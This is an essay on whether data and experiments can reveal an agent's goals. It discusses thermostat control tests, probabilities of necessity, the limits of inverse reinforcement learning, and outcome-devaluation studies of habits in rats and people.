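Kennaway's pattern rules out one kind of rival explanation, a passive return to equilibrium. A ball in a bowl settles back to a resting place after a push, but under a steady push it stays displaced, and its position correlates with the force. A near-perfect match between output and disturbance, with almost no movement in the variable between them, suggests that something is using energy to hold that variable steady, but it doesn't identify what. If we put a candle beside a thermostat, the furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about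 the thermostat might wrongly conclude that the furnace itself detects the candle.

The simulated agent also lacks feedback. She predicts the temperature once, sets the heater and never checks the result. In the second of her four cases, a thermostat would have detected the cold and turned the heating back on. Kennaway argues that a controller can't work just by sensing disturbances and calculating a response, because anything it fails to foresee then goes uncorrected. People keep warm mostly by noticing that they are cold. But Compagno and Zennaro want a model without time, and such a model can't represent an agent checking the temperature again after she sets the heater.

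### Agents who leave no trace

The test can also miss agents. Compagno and Zennaro mention one who sets the heating at random, perhaps to hide, so heating and weather stay independent. She might still reveal her presence by having the heating on more often than it would be without her, but only to someone who knew that usual rate.

An agent who does exactly what would have happened anyway cannot be detected from such data. Their example is a person who lowers her arm at the speed at which an anaesthetised arm would fall. She is acting, perhaps with a clear purpose, but every measurement of her arm would be the same if she weren't.

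Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that wants to reach a black hole and will end up there whichever way it runs. Its best strategy therefore looks the same as wandering about.

Data can also fail to reveal a goal when conditions change faster than the agent can respond. When Kennaway made the disturbances change ten times as fast as the controller could respond, the output in some of his simulations no longer correlated with any other variable. Similarly, a woman with slow radiators might adjust her heating all day to keep warm in changeable weather and leave a record that looks random. Compagno and Zennaro exclude such cases by assuming that the agent acts quickly.

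### What would favour an agent

We can ask instead which description of the behaviour is more probable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds. A "device" description lists what the system does in response to each input, while an "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it, perhaps with some errors. If the two start out equally likely, then

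P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions give to it. One way of setting the weights within each group is to favour shorter descriptions.

Thermostats are a borderline case. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so G and D stay close together, and a longer record of the heating does little to separate them. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues mention the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a mechanical description of the network, which would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

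This suggests looking at more than one switch. Suppose the woman turns on the heating when it's cold, closes the window when the heating fails, and puts on a coat when the window is stuck. A description of her as a device needs a new clause for each action, but "she wants to be warm" covers all three. The conclusion still depends on the observer's prior probabilities, as Orseau and colleagues say, and on which descriptions the observer counts as simple.

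We can also examine what produces the behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, the behaviour becomes the mark of agency, whatever produces it. In the heating example, if we opened the control box and found only a hand switch, we could rule out the thermostat and the timer. The remaining rival explanations would be gaps in the record and people operating the switch for some other reason, such as a caretaker who turns the heating on every October because his contract requires it.

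We could also check whether the behaviour changes when its effects do. In the replumbed boiler example, a person passes this test and an ordinary thermostat fails it. But Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. The record of the thermostat's behaviour is therefore evidence of a goal, though the goal may belong to an engineer or a former tenant.

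A long record sometimes contains a change like the replumbing. If the link between the thermostat setting and the weather disappears or reverses within a few days of that change, and nobody has replaced the thermostat, we have much better evidence that someone in the room is trying to control its temperature.

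## Can data show which goal it was and what would have happened without it?

Someone who takes up a sport may lose weight, get fit, live longer and win medals. Even if we accept that she trains for some purpose, knowing all of these effects wouldn't tell us which of them she was after, because they occur together. Compagno calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference.

A longer training log doesn't help us identify her aim if each possible aim would have made her train equally often and training always has the same effects. The log is then equally probable under every hypothesis about her aim, so our confidence in each hypothesis stays the same.

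In Compagno's causal graph, training leads to weight loss, weight loss to fitness, and fitness to a longer life. A separate arrow runs from training to medals. If we guess that people train to get fit, their actual aim might instead be a later effect in the chain (a longer life), an earlier one (weight loss) or one on the other branch (medals). He calls these "confounding effects".

We can learn more from records in which one effect sometimes occurs without the others. Compagno mainly recommends an experiment, but he thinks observation can sometimes replace one. We would need data on people who enter competitions and people who don't, and would have to adjust for things like age, which affects both how much people train and whether they win. If those who never compete train just as much, he takes this as evidence that people don't train for medals.

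People choose whether to compete partly based on what they want, which makes it hard to identify their goals by comparing those who compete with those who don't. Suppose 100 athletes train for medals and enter every competition, while another 100 train to get fit and enter none. The non-competitors all train without competing, so we can infer that they aren't after medals, but we learn very little about why the competitors train. The comparison would be more informative if something unrelated to the athletes' aims, such as a cancelled season, had kept some of them from competing.

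A training log has dates, distances and times but rarely the athlete's intention, so we usually can't just look it up. We can ask people why they train, but they may have forgotten, may prefer a flattering answer, or may never have put their reasons into words.

### If intentions were on record

Even a reliable record, for every Saturday, of who intended to get fit and who trained would not by itself settle the intention counterfactual. If a woman intended to get fit and trained, we would still need to know whether she would have stayed at home without that intention.

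Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper written in 2000, call the chance that the answer is yes a "probability of necessity". Write I = 1 if she has the intention and A = 1 if she trains. Then

PN = P(A would have been 0 if I had been 0 | I = 1, A = 1).

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, and this one belongs to the highest:

- Association: how often do people who have the intention train?
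- Intervention: how often would people train if we took the intention away from them?
- Counterfactual: of the people who had the intention and trained, how many would have stayed at home without it?

The counterfactual question is about what the same person would do with and without the intention, and we see her in only one of those situations. An experiment can remove the intention from some people and leave it in others, but it can't show what a woman who trained with the intention would have done without it.

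Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this gap is almost universal. They showed in their causal hierarchy theorem that almost any structural causal model has a counterpart that agrees with it on every question at the lower levels but disagrees at a higher one. Here "almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

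A randomised trial can fail to show what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment. Suppose half of the patients, chosen at random, receive a treatment. In one model, a coin toss decides whether a patient recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In the other, patients whose coin lands heads recover only if treated, and those whose coin lands tails recover only if untreated. In both models, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover and the rest die, so the trial would give the same result. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first model, and would have lived without treatment in the second. Similarly, an intention might have no effect on how many people train, even if none of the people who train with it would have trained without it.

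There are exceptions. If experiments showed that everyone with the intention trains and nobody without it does, the probability of necessity would have to be 1. The theorem concerns what we can infer from data alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. We can often infer more by adding assumptions about how the data arose.

### How far the rates narrow it down

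Suppose 80% of people with the intention train, and 50% of people without it. Suppose also that there is no confounding, so that people who lack the intention train exactly as often as the others would if they lacked it too. Call the first rate p and the second q. When p is at least as large as q, Tian and Pearl show that

(p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p.

With our numbers, the lower limit is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the upper limit is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. So between 37.5% and 62.5% of the people who trained and intended to get fit would not have trained without that intention.

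No cleverer analysis of these rates could narrow the range, because both ends are possible. Here are two populations of 100 people, sorted by what each person would do:

| What the person would do | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Train with or without the intention | 50 | 30 |
| Train only with it | 30 | 50 |
| Train only without it | 0 | 20 |
| Never train | 20 | 0 |

In both populations, 80 people would train if everyone had the intention and 50 would train if nobody did. But the intention is necessary for 30 of the 80 in the first population and for 50 of the 80 in the second.

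The populations differ because the second contains people who would train only *without* the intention. If we can rule such people out, the answer is exactly 0.375. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It often seems safe in medicine, since a poison seldom protects anyone, but it is less safe for intentions. For example, if "training" means running, a woman who enjoys a run on Saturdays might swim instead once she decides to get fit, because she has read that swimming is better exercise.

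The lower limit exceeds one half only if people with the intention act more than twice as often as people without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used the same threshold, a doubling of risk, to decide whether an exposure probably caused a disease. Here the ratio is 1.6, so even with reliable records and no confounding, we couldn't say that a given woman would more likely than not have stayed at home without the intention.

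Confounding makes things much worse. Perhaps people with free mornings are more likely both to plan to get fit and to train. If we have only observational data and can't rule out causes like this, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the people who lack the intention divide evenly into those who would always train and those who never would. The same rates are then compatible with two accounts of the people who have it:

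- 80% of them would train anyway and 20% never would, so the probability of necessity is 0.
- 80% of them train only because of the intention and 20% never would, so it is 1.

Neither account includes anyone who would train without the intention but not with it, so assuming monotonicity doesn't rule either out. It would help to know how often people would train if none of them had the intention, but the log doesn't include that.

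These calculations treat the intention as either present or absent. But someone who didn't intend to get fit might intend to win a medal or meet friends, or have no particular intention, and she might train in only some of these cases. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds for variables with any number of values, which would let us ask about each alternative separately.

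Even an exact figure wouldn't be the share of people who trained *in order to* get fit. Some people may have trained to get fit but would have trained without that goal too, because another reason was also enough or would have taken its place. A probability of necessity of 0.375 is therefore compatible with everyone in the group having trained for fitness.

### From choices to goals

When nobody has recorded people's intentions, we can try to infer them from their choices. Computer scientists call one version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and learns how to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According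 to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to act on.

The first obstacle is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, for example, all behaviour is equally good, so no behaviour could count against that hypothesis. To choose among them, Ng and Russell picked the reward function on which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the data don't favour it over the others that fit.

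Later methods usually assume that people choose noisily, taking better options more often than worse ones. In a common version, someone choosing between two options whose values differ by d takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). We can then infer the difference in value from how often she takes each option, but not the values themselves. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that adding the same amount to the value of every option in a state leaves her choices unchanged.

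This might sound harmless, but it can change what the agent is after. Suppose a woman decides in January whether to train. If she trains she will be fit in February, and if she rests she won't. Here are two hypotheses about what she values:

- Being fit is worth 2 to her, and training is a chore worth −1.
- Training is a pleasure worth 1 to her, and being fit is worth nothing.

Training beats resting by 1 under both hypotheses, so she trains with probability 0.73 under both. She trains to get fit under the first and for its own sake under the second. We got the second from the first by subtracting 2 from the reward for being fit and adding 2 to the reward for the act that leads there. This change is called potential shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't distinguish reward functions that differ only in this way.

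*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a matching result for a fixed environment and starting point. The only reward changes that leave a noisily optimal agent's behaviour unchanged are potential shaping, changes to the rewards of situations that never arise, and combinations of the two.

Together these two kinds of change cover all three of Compagno's confounding effects, so the problem Compagno describes about intentions is also a theorem about rewards. Potential shaping moves value back along a chain, from a longer life to fitness or from fitness to weight loss. Medals are on another branch, so they come under the other kind of change. If everyone who gets fit also wins a medal, someone who values fitness and someone who values medals differ only in how they would rate fitness without a medal or a medal without fitness, and neither ever happens.

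Economists avoid the ambiguity by fixing some of the values in advance, for instance by setting the payoff of one option to zero. This is harmless if we only want to predict behaviour in the same environment, but not for our question, because setting the value of being fit to zero would assume that the woman trains for its own sake.

A second agent can make it harder to infer a goal from data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another, and shows that a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to identify the responding player's rewards. The paper's target is therefore only a reward function that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one, but even that can be impossible to find from a single pair.

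### Which counterfactuals we can still answer

We can sometimes know what someone would have done without knowing what she wants. If every set of preferences that fits the data implies the same answer to a counterfactual question, we don't need to know which set is hers. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when this happens.

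In their models, someone repeatedly chooses among options, and each choice affects the state she faces next. With three options and four states, there are twelve unknown payoffs. The three choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only two of them are independent. That gives us eight facts and leaves four payoffs undetermined, even if we already know how much she discounts the future and how the noise in her choices is distributed.

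Some counterfactuals don't depend on the free payoffs. We can work out how people would choose if a payoff changed by a known amount, such as a fee of a given size, or if an option were removed (with some conditions if removing it also removes states). But we generally can't work out how they would choose if an action's effects changed. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit several earlier papers with the results about fees and changed effects, and add the one about removed options.

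This is a problem for an account of purpose, because "had training not led to fitness" and "had she been going to be fit whatever she did" both suppose that an action has different effects. The intention counterfactual has a similar problem if we read it as supposing that she doesn't value being fit, since that changes a payoff by an amount we don't know. The table shows how often the woman in the example would train.

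| What we change | If she trains to get fit | If she trains for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 73% |
| She has to pay a fee worth 2 to train | 27% | 27% |
| Training no longer makes her fit | 27% | 73% |
| She will be fit whether she trains or not | 27% | 73% |
| She doesn't value being fit | 27% | 73% |

We can predict her response to the fee without knowing her goal. We could learn her goal from her responses to the other three changes, but for that reason we can't predict those responses from her past choices.

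The same thing happens with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues looked at an earlier model of how American field owners decide whether to plant crops. The model assumed that some costs of switching land use were zero. They estimated these costs from land prices instead and rejected the assumption. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But when they raised the cost of replanting, much as a fertiliser tax would, the two versions predicted different responses, sometimes in opposite directions.

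Correct assumptions about the form of people's preferences can help. If we know that training is a chore worth −1 to the woman, then being fit must be worth 2, and we can fill in the first column of the table. Watching her in several environments can also help. If an injury kept her from getting fit one winter and she trained as much as ever, that would be evidence that fitness was not her aim. Observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of effects is known to remove this kind of ambiguity altogether.

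### Goals and mistakes

That result requires the behaviour to be optimal, and people make mistakes. The woman described earlier buys a coffee because she can't resist it, even though she doesn't think it is worth the money. Her purchases look the same as those of someone who values coffee more and has no trouble with self-control.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this. They suppose that we know exactly what a person would do in every situation she could face. We then try to explain her behaviour by combining a reward function, which represents what she wants, with a "planner", which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of her biases. They show that for any reward function whatever, some planner produces the behaviour we see. For a woman who trains on Saturdays, the possible explanations include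 these:

- She wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do each thing she does for its own sake, and always does what she wants most at that moment.
- She wants to be unfit, but is so bad at planning that she always does the opposite of what would help.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule these out, however silly they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Given the simplest pair that fits the woman's behaviour, we can apply the planner to the reward function to compute what she does, then write a new planner that produces those actions whatever the reward. The extra steps are short in any reasonable programming language, so an explanation on which she wants nothing is always about as simple as the simplest one. The reversed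 explanation is even easier to construct, because we only need to put minus signs in front of her wants and her planning, and the two signs cancel out.

They also think the sensible explanation is much more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality on which people and cultures disagree. This part of the paper is a conjecture, supported by examples. Even without it, the reversed explanation is a serious problem, because we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to be fit or unfit.

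These explanations also imply different counterfactuals. On the ordinary explanation, the woman wouldn't have trained if she hadn't wanted to get fit, while on the first of the three above, she would have trained regardless of what she wanted. Even a complete record of what she does wouldn't show which explanation is right.

I don't think this should make us sceptical about goals in general, but we do need to state our assumptions. When Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices, for example, they avoid inferring reversed goals only by assuming that agents are fairly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Their result also covers only behaviour. Someone who could see how the woman's brain produced her behaviour would have more evidence,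 but would still need some account of which brain states count as wants.

### Inferring a goal from a path

In practice, researchers assume a particular degree of rationality and see how well that assumption explains behaviour. One approach is inverse planning, which Chris Baker and colleagues developed as a model of how we understand each other's actions. It uses Bayes's rule to find the beliefs and desires that would make someone's actions rational.

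Suppose a walker is going to either a café or a library. At a junction, turning left would leave her two blocks from the café and four from the library, and turning right would reverse these distances. Suppose also that she chooses each turn with probability proportional to e^(−d/2), where d is the remaining distance to her goal in blocks. She then turns left with probability 0.73 if she wants the café and 0.27 if she wants the library. If we initially thought both goals equally likely, seeing her turn left should make us 73% confident that she is going to the café, and seeing her do the same at a second junction like the first would raise this to 88%. But if the café is on the way to the library, each step towards the café shortens both distances equally, so we learn nothing about her goal until she stops there or walks past.

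In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do something similar. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences, and some wrongly believe certain places are closed. The network first estimates a pedestrian's desires and beliefs from her walks, then uses these estimates and her current path to predict where she is going.

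Given half of a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, both for pedestrians it had trained on and for new ones, compared with about 4% for guessing. Given the whole walk, it was right 56% of the time for familiar pedestrians, while an inverse-planning program with a good model of how the pedestrians move was right 93% of the time. So accuracy depends heavily on the assumption about how people move.

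Doering and colleagues also used the network to answer counterfactual questions. When they replaced its estimate of a pedestrian's desires with a profile in which she wanted only one kind of place, the probability it assigned to places of that kind rose by about 34 percentage points on average. When they changed its estimate of her beliefs so that she thought her destination was closed, it became less likely to predict that she would go there.

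These answers come from a model whose structure the researchers chose to match the simulation. During training, they also gave the network the pedestrians' true desires and beliefs, which real records of where people walk do not contain. They do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal those desires and beliefs.

Two details show why the labels matter. The network infers a false belief partly from the fact that someone has stopped going to a place she used to like. A real person might have stopped because she no longer likes it, but in the simulation preferences never change. And when the researchers removed the part of the network that estimates beliefs, it predicted destinations to within one percentage point of its original performance. A model can predict well where people go without having learned what they believe.

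### What each assumption buys

The assumptions below are roughly in the order they came up. An investigator wouldn't need all of them, because those about recorded intentions and those about choices belong to different methods.

| Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|
| An act's effects sometimes come apart for reasons unrelated to people's aims | Evidence against some of the candidate goals |
| The record of intentions is accurate | The rates of acting with and without an intention |
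| There is no confounding | Limits on the probability of necessity: 0.375 to 0.625 in the example |
| There is no confounding, and the intention never stops anyone from acting | An exact probability: 0.375 in the example |
| People choose noisily but well, in a known and fixed environment | Their response to a known fee or a lost option, but not their goal |
| We know what some options are worth to them | A single goal, if those values are right |
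| We see them choose well in environments where the same acts have different effects | Most of what potential shaping hides |
| We know how they fall short of rationality | Grounds for rejecting empty and reversed goals |
| We have true examples of beliefs and desires to train on | A model that can estimate both for similar agents |

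## What can experiments settle that observation cannot?

Someone who works only from records has to wait for events to separate an act's effects, but an experimenter can block one effect and see whether people keep doing the act. Compagno calls this "interference". To find out whether people train to win medals, he suggests randomly dividing athletes into two groups and forbidding one group to compete.

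Randomising helps in the earlier example, where 100 athletes train to win medals and compete, and another 100 train to get fit and don't compete. If an experimenter bans a random half of all 200 from competing, about 50 of the 100 banned athletes will stop training, and none of the others will. She can conclude that about half of the 200 athletes train only if they have a chance of a medal.

Compagno denies that this is a causal experiment, since training leads to medals and not the other way round. But the ban causally affects training by changing what the athletes expect to get from it, which affects whether they train. If the ban had no causal influence on training, there would be no reason to assign it at random.

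### Further, mediating and parallel effects

Compagno names the three kinds of confounding effect by their position in the causal graph. If the hypothesis is that people train to get fit, medals are a parallel effect, a longer life is a further effect, and weight loss is a mediating effect.

A ban on competitions blocks the medals. To block a longer life, Compagno imagines forcing people to smoke. He can't block weight loss alone, because in his graph nobody gets fit without losing weight. He therefore blocks fitness, with a strict no-protein diet on which people still lose weight. If they go on training, then neither fitness nor anything that follows from it was their aim. (His table for this test marks the diet as absent, which must be a slip, since the diet is what keeps people from getting fit.)

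The table shows what a person with a single aim would do in each test, if the graph is right.

| Her only aim | Banned from competing | Made to smoke | No-protein diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing weight | Trains | Trains | Trains |
| Getting fit | Trains | Trains | Stops |
| Living longer | Trains | Stops | Stops |
| Winning medals | Stops | Trains | Trains |

Each row is different, so the three tests together can identify the aim. But someone who trains to lose weight or to meet her friends also goes on training in all three. We find the first aim by elimination, which works only if the graph includes every effect that people might want. Real tests would also be less precise than the table suggests, because smoking makes people less fit as well as shortening their lives, and an athlete on a no-protein diet probably wins fewer medals.

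Compagno says that if people train to live longer, the hypothesis that they train to get fit stops too early in the chain of effects. That hypothesis may still be true, since someone can get fit as a means to a longer life, just as the woman at the stove boils water as a means to making noodles. The tests identify the last effect in the chain that matters to the person, but the person may intend the earlier effects too.

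People in one sample may also have different aims. Suppose the ban reduces the total number of training sessions by 30%. Perhaps 30% of the athletes trained for medals and have stopped, or perhaps everyone cares a little about medals and trains a little less. Some athletes might even train more because they no longer spend their weekends travelling to competitions, so the total would understate how many others had stopped. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter has to track each athlete, preferably while imposing and lifting the ban several times.

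Athletes who want both medals and fitness, and would train for either, are harder to detect. They keep training with either the ban or the diet alone, so each test suggests that the blocked effect doesn't matter to them. They stop only if the experimenter blocks both effects. Compagno and Zennaro mention a method that tests every combination of effects, but admit that it becomes impractical as the number of effects grows. The four effects of training already have 15 combinations.

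### The simulated smoker

Compagno and Zennaro demonstrate interference with a simulated agent who smokes. Smoking gives her pleasure, P, and damages her lungs, D. As in their heating example, she responds to what would have happened if she had not intervened. In that case a coin toss decides whether smoking occurs (S = 1) or not (S = 0), and the equations are:

- P = 1 + 0.5S + noise
- D = 0.3S + noise

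Each noise term has a standard normal distribution, and the agent smokes if P would be above 1. The probability of this is 0.5 when S is 0 and 0.69 when S is 1, so she smokes about 60% of the time. If the experimenter sets P to 0, she never smokes. If the experimenter sets D to 0, she still smokes about 60% of the time, because her rule doesn't depend on damage. Compagno and Zennaro conclude that the test correctly identifies pleasure, not lung damage, as her aim.

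But her rule is odd for someone who smokes for pleasure. She smokes when she would have plenty of pleasure anyway, whereas the simulated heating agent turned on the heating when the room would otherwise be cold. The table compares her with an agent who follows the reverse rule and smokes when pleasure would otherwise be 1 or less.

| What the experimenter does | Smokes if pleasure would be above 1 | Smokes if pleasure would be 1 or less |
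|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% |
| Sets pleasure to 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Sets pleasure to 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Removes only the pleasure that smoking adds | 50% | 50% |
| Sets damage to 0 | 60% | 40% |

Compagno and Zennaro's agent always smokes when pleasure is set to 2 whatever she does. The supplied-effect counterfactual is therefore false of her, although it should be true of someone who smokes only to get pleasure. Setting pleasure to 0 removes more than the effect of smoking, because pleasure averages 1 without smoking. If we remove only the 0.5 that smoking adds, she still smokes half the time. The simulation shows that an experiment can find which variable an agent's rule depends on. It doesn't show that she acts *in order to* raise that variable, since the test would also pick out pleasure for the agent with the reversed rule.

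### Aims and deterrents

The same difficulty arises when an effect puts people off. A woman who would give up smoking if it did more damage is sensitive to the damage, but she doesn't smoke in order to damage her lungs. Compagno and Zennaro suggest using their method to find which effects of a treatment patients dislike enough to stop it. Those effects are deterrents rather than the patients' aims.

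Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 3 to a smoker, and the damage and the price each subtract 1, so smoking is worth 1. Without the pleasure, it would be worth −2 and she would stop. If the damage were three times as bad, it would be worth −1 and she would also stop. An experimenter who asked only which changes affect her smoking would list both pleasure and damage.

Removing an effect that a smoker is after makes smoking less attractive to her, while removing a deterrent makes it more attractive. Experimenters should therefore remove effects rather than increase them, and record whether people do the act more or less often. This rules out deterrents, but an effect that remains may be only a condition of acting rather than an aim, as Kamm argues about the civilian deaths in her bombing case.

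### Making the result unwanted

Blocking an effect also gives people a chance to learn. Suppose the banned athletes train for a few months without winning anything and gradually give up. They may have been training in order to win medals. Or they may never have trained for the sake of a medal, and winning medals had only strengthened a routine that faded once the medals stopped. Psychologists have the same problem with a hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever. The rat may press in order to get the food, or past rewards may simply have trained it to press whenever it sees the lever.

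In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) developed a method, now known as outcome devaluation, to separate these explanations. In each of two experiments, they trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The rats got the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

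Finally, Adams and Dickinson let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Every rat had acquired an aversion to one of the two foods, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

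Withholding the food during the test matters because a rat that got a disgusting pellet after each press would soon press less, even if it had never connected the lever with the pellets before. Without food, the rat can't learn that connection, so the aversion can reduce its pressing only if the rat already knows which food the lever produces and uses that knowledge in deciding whether to press.

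Devaluation comes closer to the intention counterfactual than interference does. The experimenter changes how much the rat wants the food, but as far as the rat knows, pressing the lever still produces food and no food will come otherwise. This tests Compagno's "want" version of the counterfactual, that if the rat didn't want the food, it wouldn't press.

However, making an animal averse to a food does more than remove its desire for it. A rat that presses only because it likes pressing, and doesn't care about the pellets, may well stop if the pellets now disgust it, because pressing has an unpleasant consequence. Adams and Dickinson's result shows that the rats used what they knew about the consequences of pressing. It is slightly weaker evidence that they had been pressing for the food, although that is much the likelier explanation for hungry animals. Feeding an animal until it is full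 comes closer to making it indifferent to the food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice could drink a flavoured liquid for 45 minutes before each test. After limited training, they pressed less if this was the flavour they had earned than if it was a different one.

### Habits

After extensive training, rats often go on pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists take as the mark of a habit. Dickinson argued that this happens because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its pressing, not because of the amount of training itself. In support, he pointed out that rats can form habits even after limited training if the amount of food they get depends only weakly on how much they press. The effect of extensive training is also less uniform than textbook accounts suggest. In *Instrumental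 responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that extensively trained rats still responded less for a food that had been devalued.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed as often as rats without one when tested without food. Once pressing produced food again, the averse rats pressed less. So they did dislike the food, but this affected their pressing only when they received it.

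If a rat would press a lever for food whether or not it wanted the food, the intention counterfactual (that it would not press if it did not want the food) seems false of it. But the rat presses because pressing has produced food in the past, so its behaviour fits Larry Wright's account of acting for a goal. A devaluation experiment, which makes the food unwanted and tests whether the rat still presses, can distinguish acting for a result now from acting because of past results, while a record of lever presses alone may not.

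A companion test changes the connection between the act and its result. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), people first earned coins with probability 0.6 in each second when they pressed a key, and never when they didn't. Later, pressing still paid with probability 0.6, but not pressing paid with probability 0.9. This is close to the supplied-effect counterfactual, because the coins now come without the act. However, participants had to discover the change from the coins they received, so this test doesn't exclude new learning as Adams and Dickinson's does.

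Molinero and colleagues gave people four times as much practice with one key as with another, expecting pressing the first to become a habit. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, people pressed the less practised key in 88% of the available seconds during training and 36% during the test, and the more practised key in 90% and 38%. Two further experiments also found no effect of the extra practice.

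*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people through practice. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 training trials. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so the students no longer had a reason to press the pedal for that wrist. In another, people pressed keys for chocolate or popcorn on one day (about 2,100 responses on average) or three days (about 11,400), then ate as much as they wanted of one of the snacks. Both groups then pressed less for that snack, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

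De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, and some of their own participants kept pressing for the snack they had eaten. But this persistence could reflect either a strong habit or weak control over one's actions, and the test can't distinguish between them.

### Did they stop wanting it?

Another explanation for persistence is that the person still wanted the result, or something else the act would bring. This has become part of a wider dispute about how much of human behaviour is habitual. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) open their review with a professor who tries to enter his office building through a door he knows is closed for renovation. The familiar surroundings may have triggered the movement directly, or the goal of reaching his office may still have guided him. *Reasons to Remain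 Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to the review, argues that Wood and colleagues dismiss goal-based explanations too easily.

The professor's case also shows that habit and purpose can coexist. He wouldn't have walked to the building if he hadn't intended to go to his office, even if habit took him to the wrong door. So whether the intention counterfactual is true of him may depend on whether we ask about the walk or the choice of door.

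Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of doubt to the snack experiments in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Two earlier teams had found that, even with a single day's training, most people didn't adjust their pressing after eating their fill, and concluded that the task produces habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think these people may still have wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, and they may have wanted some for later or just been bored. Eating one snack also made the other less appealing, so some people may have pressed equally for both because they no longer strongly preferred either.

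To make the devaluation more effective, the researchers used money instead of food and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour. They included 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one, the opposite of what one would expect if practice created habits. The other 36 included some who never pressed for the losing reward. Because these participants had pressed so rarely to begin with, the statistical method grouped them with the people who persisted.

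People who still rated the devalued reward as pleasant changed their behaviour less, in this experiment and in the two earlier ones. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. Turning a reward into a loss also creates a deterrent. Someone who had been pressing out of boredom would stop once pressing cost her money, even though she had never done it for the money. The improved test is therefore better at showing that people's behaviour isn't automatic than at showing what they were after.

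If a critic can always attribute persistence to some goal that the experimenter overlooked, no result could show that an act was a habit. *Kicking the habit* (2018) responds by requiring tests sensitive enough to detect what people know about the particular outcomes that might control their behaviour. In its experiments, more sensitive tests consistently found such knowledge behind behaviour that had looked habitual. This requirement is hard to meet with people because they often have several goals at once and may be unaware of some, as *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024) points out.

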